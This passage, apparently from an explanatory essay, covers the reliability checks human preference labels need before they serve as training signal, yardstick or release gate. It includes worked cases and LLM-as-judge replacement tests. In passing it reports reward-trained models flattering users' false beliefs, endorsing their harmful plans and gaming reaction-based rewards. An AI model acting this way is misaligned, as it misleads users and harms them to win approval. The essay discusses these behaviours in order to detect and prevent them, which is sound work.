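The stronger the optimisation pressure, the smaller the lean a developer has to worry about. Suppose raters prefer answers that agree with a user's false belief 52% of the time, and the model agrees with such beliefs in 30% of its answers before training. Under the formula used earlier, a pressure of 1 raises that to 32%, and a pressure of 5 raises it to 39%. Detecting a preference this slight takes thousands of judgments, more than most developers will collect for one check. Developers who apply heavy optimisation pressure should therefore test the trained model as well as the labels.

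The answers lead to one of six roles.

| Role | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Full training signal | A shared criterion, no clear lean, and an outside check on the trained model |
| Training signal with limited weight | Another reward that reliably penalises the flaw raters miss |
| Yardstick | Enough raters per item to settle single labels, and verdicts that match an outside check |
| Release gate | A margin of error small enough to tell a pass from a fail, a rule that predates the results, and a model that did not train on the same kind of approval |
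| Grounds for delay only | Judgments that can reveal a fault but can't show that there is none |
| Advice | None of the above |

For matters of taste, a preference that lasts through several weeks of real use can replace the outside check. For questions of value, the decision of a panel that meets the conditions described earlier can replace it.

### Three illustrative cases

These cases use invented figures. In the first, a developer has 20,000 comparisons of summaries of company reports. Raters agree on 72% of pairs and repeat 80% of their choices a week later. The developer adds 1,000 pairs in which one summary contains a known error. Raters choose the correct summary in 83% of the pairs where it is longer and 82% of those where it is shorter. With 500 pairs of each kind, the 1-point gap has a margin of error of about 5 points, so raters are unlikely to have a strong preference for length.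 A similar test finds no clear preference for confident wording.

These comparisons can be a full training signal. About one label in six is wrong, but the errors look mostly random, and the developer can check the trained model's summaries against the reports. A yardstick needs better labels, so three people should judge each of a few hundred pairs. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. For the release gate, the developer should count factual errors directly instead of asking which summary people prefer.

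The second case concerns thumbs-up ratings on personal advice. The developer finds 400 past conversations in which a user proposed a plan that two counsellors both consider harmful. Users gave a thumbs up to 82% of the rated answers that endorsed the plan and 64% of those that challenged it. Few users rate the same answer twice, so the developer can't check whether they rate consistently. The developer also rarely learns how the plan turned out. It can withdraw the model, but a user who has already quit a job can't easily get that job back.

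Training on user reactions can also give a model habits unrelated to good advice. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained models to attract "love" reactions, which users often gave at the end of a conversation. The models said "bye" more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The paper suggests rewarding these reactions only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score, instead of adding the two scores, but leaves this for future work.

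Suppose the developer separately scores the quality of a challenging answer at 0.60 and an endorsing one at 0.50. Adding their predicted thumbs-up rates (0.64 and 0.82) at full weight gives totals of 1.24 and 1.32, so training favours the endorsing answer. At a weight of 0.3, the totals are 0.79 and 0.75, so training favours the challenging answer. If the developer instead rejects any answer with a quality score below 0.55, the endorsing answer is rejected regardless of its predicted thumbs-up rate.

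This works only if the quality score detects the problem. The developer writes both kinds of answer for all 400 conversations, and the challenging one gets the higher quality score in 352 of them (88%). That could justify giving thumbs-up ratings a limited weight, but the developer should still test the trained model on new harmful plans because the quality score misses some. At release, the ratings should only be advisory, because using them as a gate would count the same approval twice.

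In the third case, raters score the harm of 500 contested prompts about drugs, protest and extremism from 0 to 100. The developer wants its model to refuse any prompt that most of a five-person panel scores above 50. The developer learns from interviews that some raters are scoring how offensive the prompt is and others how dangerous an answer would be, so it rewrites the rating question to cover only danger. A new panel is unanimous on 320 prompts and split on 180. When another panel rates all 500, its majority matches the new panel's on 98% of the unanimous prompts but only 58% of the split ones.

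That low match rate is close to what we would expect if 60% of people consider each split prompt harmful. A panel of five would judge such a prompt harmful by majority vote only 68% of the time, and two panels would reach the same verdict 57% of the time. A panel of 101 would reach the majority view about 98% of the time, but the developer would still have to decide whether 60% is enough to refuse everyone an answer.

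Kraus and Kroll use the term "latent projective content" for material that people judge from their own experience. They expect some reasonable disagreement even where guidelines can define the task well, such as when people judge an ambiguous photograph.

The developer can train on the unanimous prompts if specialists check a sample and confirm which answers would be dangerous. For the split prompts, the ratings should be advice to the people who write the refusal policy, unless a representative panel has agreed to make the rule itself. If two specialists independently warn that an answer contains dangerous instructions, the developer has grounds for delay, even if most raters saw no problem.

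### When a model may replace human raters

The most detailed published rule covers a narrower decision, whether a language model can replace the human raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares the model with each human rater in turn.

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, and the model labels them too.
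2. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether that person or the model agrees better with the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
3. The researcher calculates how often the model did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the model.
4. A t-test checks whether the model's rate is higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, ε, for the model's lower cost. The suggested values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
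5. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins at least half of the comparisons.

Suppose three skilled workers label 100 items. The model does better than the first worker on 20 items, worse on 15, and ties on 65. Counting ties for both, its rate is 85% and the worker's is 80%. It does better than the second worker on 18 items and worse on 18, and better than the third on 12 and worse on 24. With ε at 0.15, the model wins against the first two workers (p-values of about 0.0005 and 0.007) but not the third. Two wins out of three are enough to pass, although the model did worse than the third worker twice as often as it did better.

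With ε at 0.05, the same model would win none of the three comparisons. Similarly, in Calderon and colleagues' own data, nearly every model passed when ε was above 0.3 and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. They suggest a larger ε for experts because experts are reliable and expensive, but this makes the test most lenient where a bad replacement could do the most harm. They allow researchers to consider the consequences of mistakes and to raise the required share of wins above half in high-stakes work.

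Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With basic prompts, none passed on comparing two chatbot conversations, the task closest to preference labelling. Current models might do better, since the best of the six were GPT‑4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. One small model passed on the consistency of summaries largely because it gave high scores as freely as people did, and people gave the top score 89% of the time. A developer should therefore test each quality separately and check how often raters use each score.

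The test is also easier to pass against weak raters, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the humans agreed. The test can't detect errors that the raters share, such as the Great Wall myth. A pass applies only to people like those in the test. In *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), for example, a model beat all three human raters on sets of 74 and 72 questions, but the raters were all graduate students in language technology.

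Many projects can't use the test because each person rates only a few items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated ten pairs each, which was too few to test the model against any one person. The paper reports only how often the model did at least as well as the person it was compared with.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *AltRA-Test* by testing panels instead of individuals. They draw a random sample of items and three human labels for each, then calculate Krippendorff's alpha. They replace one of the three labels with the model's, recalculate alpha, and repeat the whole process many times. The model passes if, in about 95% of the rounds, alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the all-human alpha.

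If the human alpha is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60 and the allowance is 0.06, so the mixed panel needs an alpha above 0.34. The model's own agreement with people could be even lower, as low as about 0.31, because only two of the three pairings in a mixed panel include the model.

About 100 items were often enough for this test. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 71 of 201 combinations passed with the default prompt. That rose to 95 when Omar and colleagues picked the best of several prompts for each model, though trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck. They warn that a model can pass overall but disagree with a smaller group, and suggest running the test separately for each group. That would matter for the contested prompts, where a grader that matches most raters might miss what a minority finds dangerous.

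### An acceptance rule fixed in advance

A developer can also commit to a rule before it knows the result. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, did this for a small Tamil-English model. They kept 100 prompts sealed until they had chosen a final version, then had another model, Kimi K3, compare the final version's answers with those of two earlier versions. Kimi judged each pair in both orders. A preference for the final version counted as +1, a preference for the earlier one as −1, and a tie as 0. Net preference is the average of these scores multiplied by 100.

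The rule required the final version to have a net preference of at least +10 over each of the two earlier versions, with a 95% interval entirely above zero. The final version scored +30 over the version that the public had tried (interval +14.5 to +45.0), but only +3 over the other (interval −12.5 to +18.5). It therefore failed the rule, but the team released it anyway.

The rule was still useful. Kumaresan and colleagues claim an improvement only over the public preview, and they list the release among five departures from their written plans. Without the rule, they could have reported the +30 and left out the +3. But if a developer can ignore a failed test, the test is advisory rather than a release gate. The release was also hard to reverse, because anyone can download the model's weights.

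The test was too small for its threshold. With 100 prompts, the margin of error was about 15 points, so a result of +10 could not have met the interval requirement. The 200 prompts the team had planned would still have left a margin of about 11 points. About 240 would have been enough.

The judge was also inconsistent. It rated the same answers from one model to another set of 100 prompts four times, and called 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable. No human rated the sealed comparison, and all the prompts came from a single writer. Running the alternative annotator test on 100 similar pairs would have shown whether Kimi was a fair substitute for Tamil speakers.

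A decision rule set in advance should specify the prompts, the comparison models, the graders, the threshold and the sample size, as well as who may override the rule and on what grounds. The developer should also calculate beforehand whether the sample is large enough for a good model to pass.

### No standard links reliability to use

No published standard appears to say how reliable human judgments must be before a developer may train on them, measure models against them or let them block a release. Kraus and Kroll say the field has no widely accepted standard even for analysing preference data. Calderon and colleagues point out that there is no universal threshold for measures such as accuracy, which is one reason their test compares a model with people instead. Omar and colleagues come closest to setting a standard by recommending their test only when human raters have an alpha of at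 least 0.2, but this is a recommendation in a research paper and covers only the replacement of raters.

Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or give less weight to answers without an opinion behind them, interpret unstable preferences with caution, fix the question when the measurement is at fault, and train on genuine preferences. Their scheme sets no numerical thresholds for these categories and doesn't cover release gates.

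Schools have faced a similar problem for longer, because computers now score many pupils' essays. Developers usually compare the computer's scores with human ones using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more than small ones. The measures in a 2024 Texas Education Agency study include both this kappa and exact agreement. ACT (2021), a testing organisation, summarises ten high-level standards for building scoring systems. Yet Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, says it remains unclear how high this kappa should be before a system is used. Because human scores contain errors, Uto calculates the highest kappa that a perfect system could reach on a given dataset. *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* also questions using the measure as a threshold for accepting a system.

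China issued a national standard on data annotation for generative AI in April 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft of it as *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications*. CSET had not found a public copy of the full final text when it published the translation, so outsiders could not easily check whether the final version contains such a rule.

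### Promoting and demoting a source

A new source of judgments should start as advisory. The developer can give it a stronger role after it passes the relevant checks on two separate samples, ideally from different months. The stronger role should cover only the task and raters that the developer tested, because raters who judge summaries well may not judge medical advice well.

If the guidelines, raters or models change substantially, a set of judgments should lose its role until a new sample confirms it. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a reward model trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5% of choices in the September batch but only 57.2% in the October batch. Some of that drop may come from different conversations rather than changed preferences, but either way the old reward model predicted the new choices poorly.

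The clearest reason to make a set of judgments advisory is that the reward based on them rises while an outside measure falls. For the twelfth version of the *CharacterFlywheel* chatbot, a reward model trained on user conversations scored the new answers higher more than 70% of the time, but live users became less engaged. The chatbot had also started using far more emojis. The developers changed the rater guidelines and the training data for later versions, and emoji use fell. Engagement is a questionable measure of whether a chatbot is good for people, but the drop showed that the reward model no longer predicted what users would do.

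Demotion to an advisory role should be quick and provisional. Suppose a developer tests its raters every three months for a preference for longer answers and demotes them whenever the result is significant at the 5% level. Raters with no such preference would have about a 19% chance of being demoted within a year. If the developer instead stops using their labels for new training after the first significant result, but makes the demotion permanent only if a second sample confirms it, the chance of permanently demoting them by mistake falls to about 1%. The developer should also retest models already trained on the labels, because demoting the raters doesn't undo that training.

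### The cost of checking

One objection to these checks is that they cost too much. Suppose a project buys 20,000 labels at $0.50 each, for $10,000. Repeating 5% of them costs $500. Adding 1,000 pairs with known answers costs $3,500, at $0.50 to label each pair and $3 to check its answer. Twelve interviews at $50 each cost $600. The checks then total $4,600, nearly half the price of the labels.

However, most of these costs don't grow with the dataset. For 200,000 labels at the same price, these checks would cost $9,100, or 9% of the $100,000 spent on labels. The objection is therefore much stronger for small datasets. Checks also take time, which may matter more than money to a company trying to release a model before its competitors.

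Other fields accept similar extra work when scores have consequences. Palermo reports in *The Quest for Consistency* that US state testing programmes typically have two people score 10% to 20% of written answers. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even a small set of repeated items can be informative, but acknowledge that nobody knows how little checking is enough.

A developer can also decide how much to check judgments based on their role. Thumbs-up ratings that people only read need almost no checking. Labels for a small, reversible style change might need repeat labels and a quick test for length bias, while labels that will shape medical advice for millions of users need the full set of checks. A team that can't afford to check 20,000 labels could buy 10,000 and spend most of the savings on checks. Random errors would matter somewhat more in the smaller dataset, but the team would have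 a much better chance of noticing a bias that the extra 10,000 labels would have shared.
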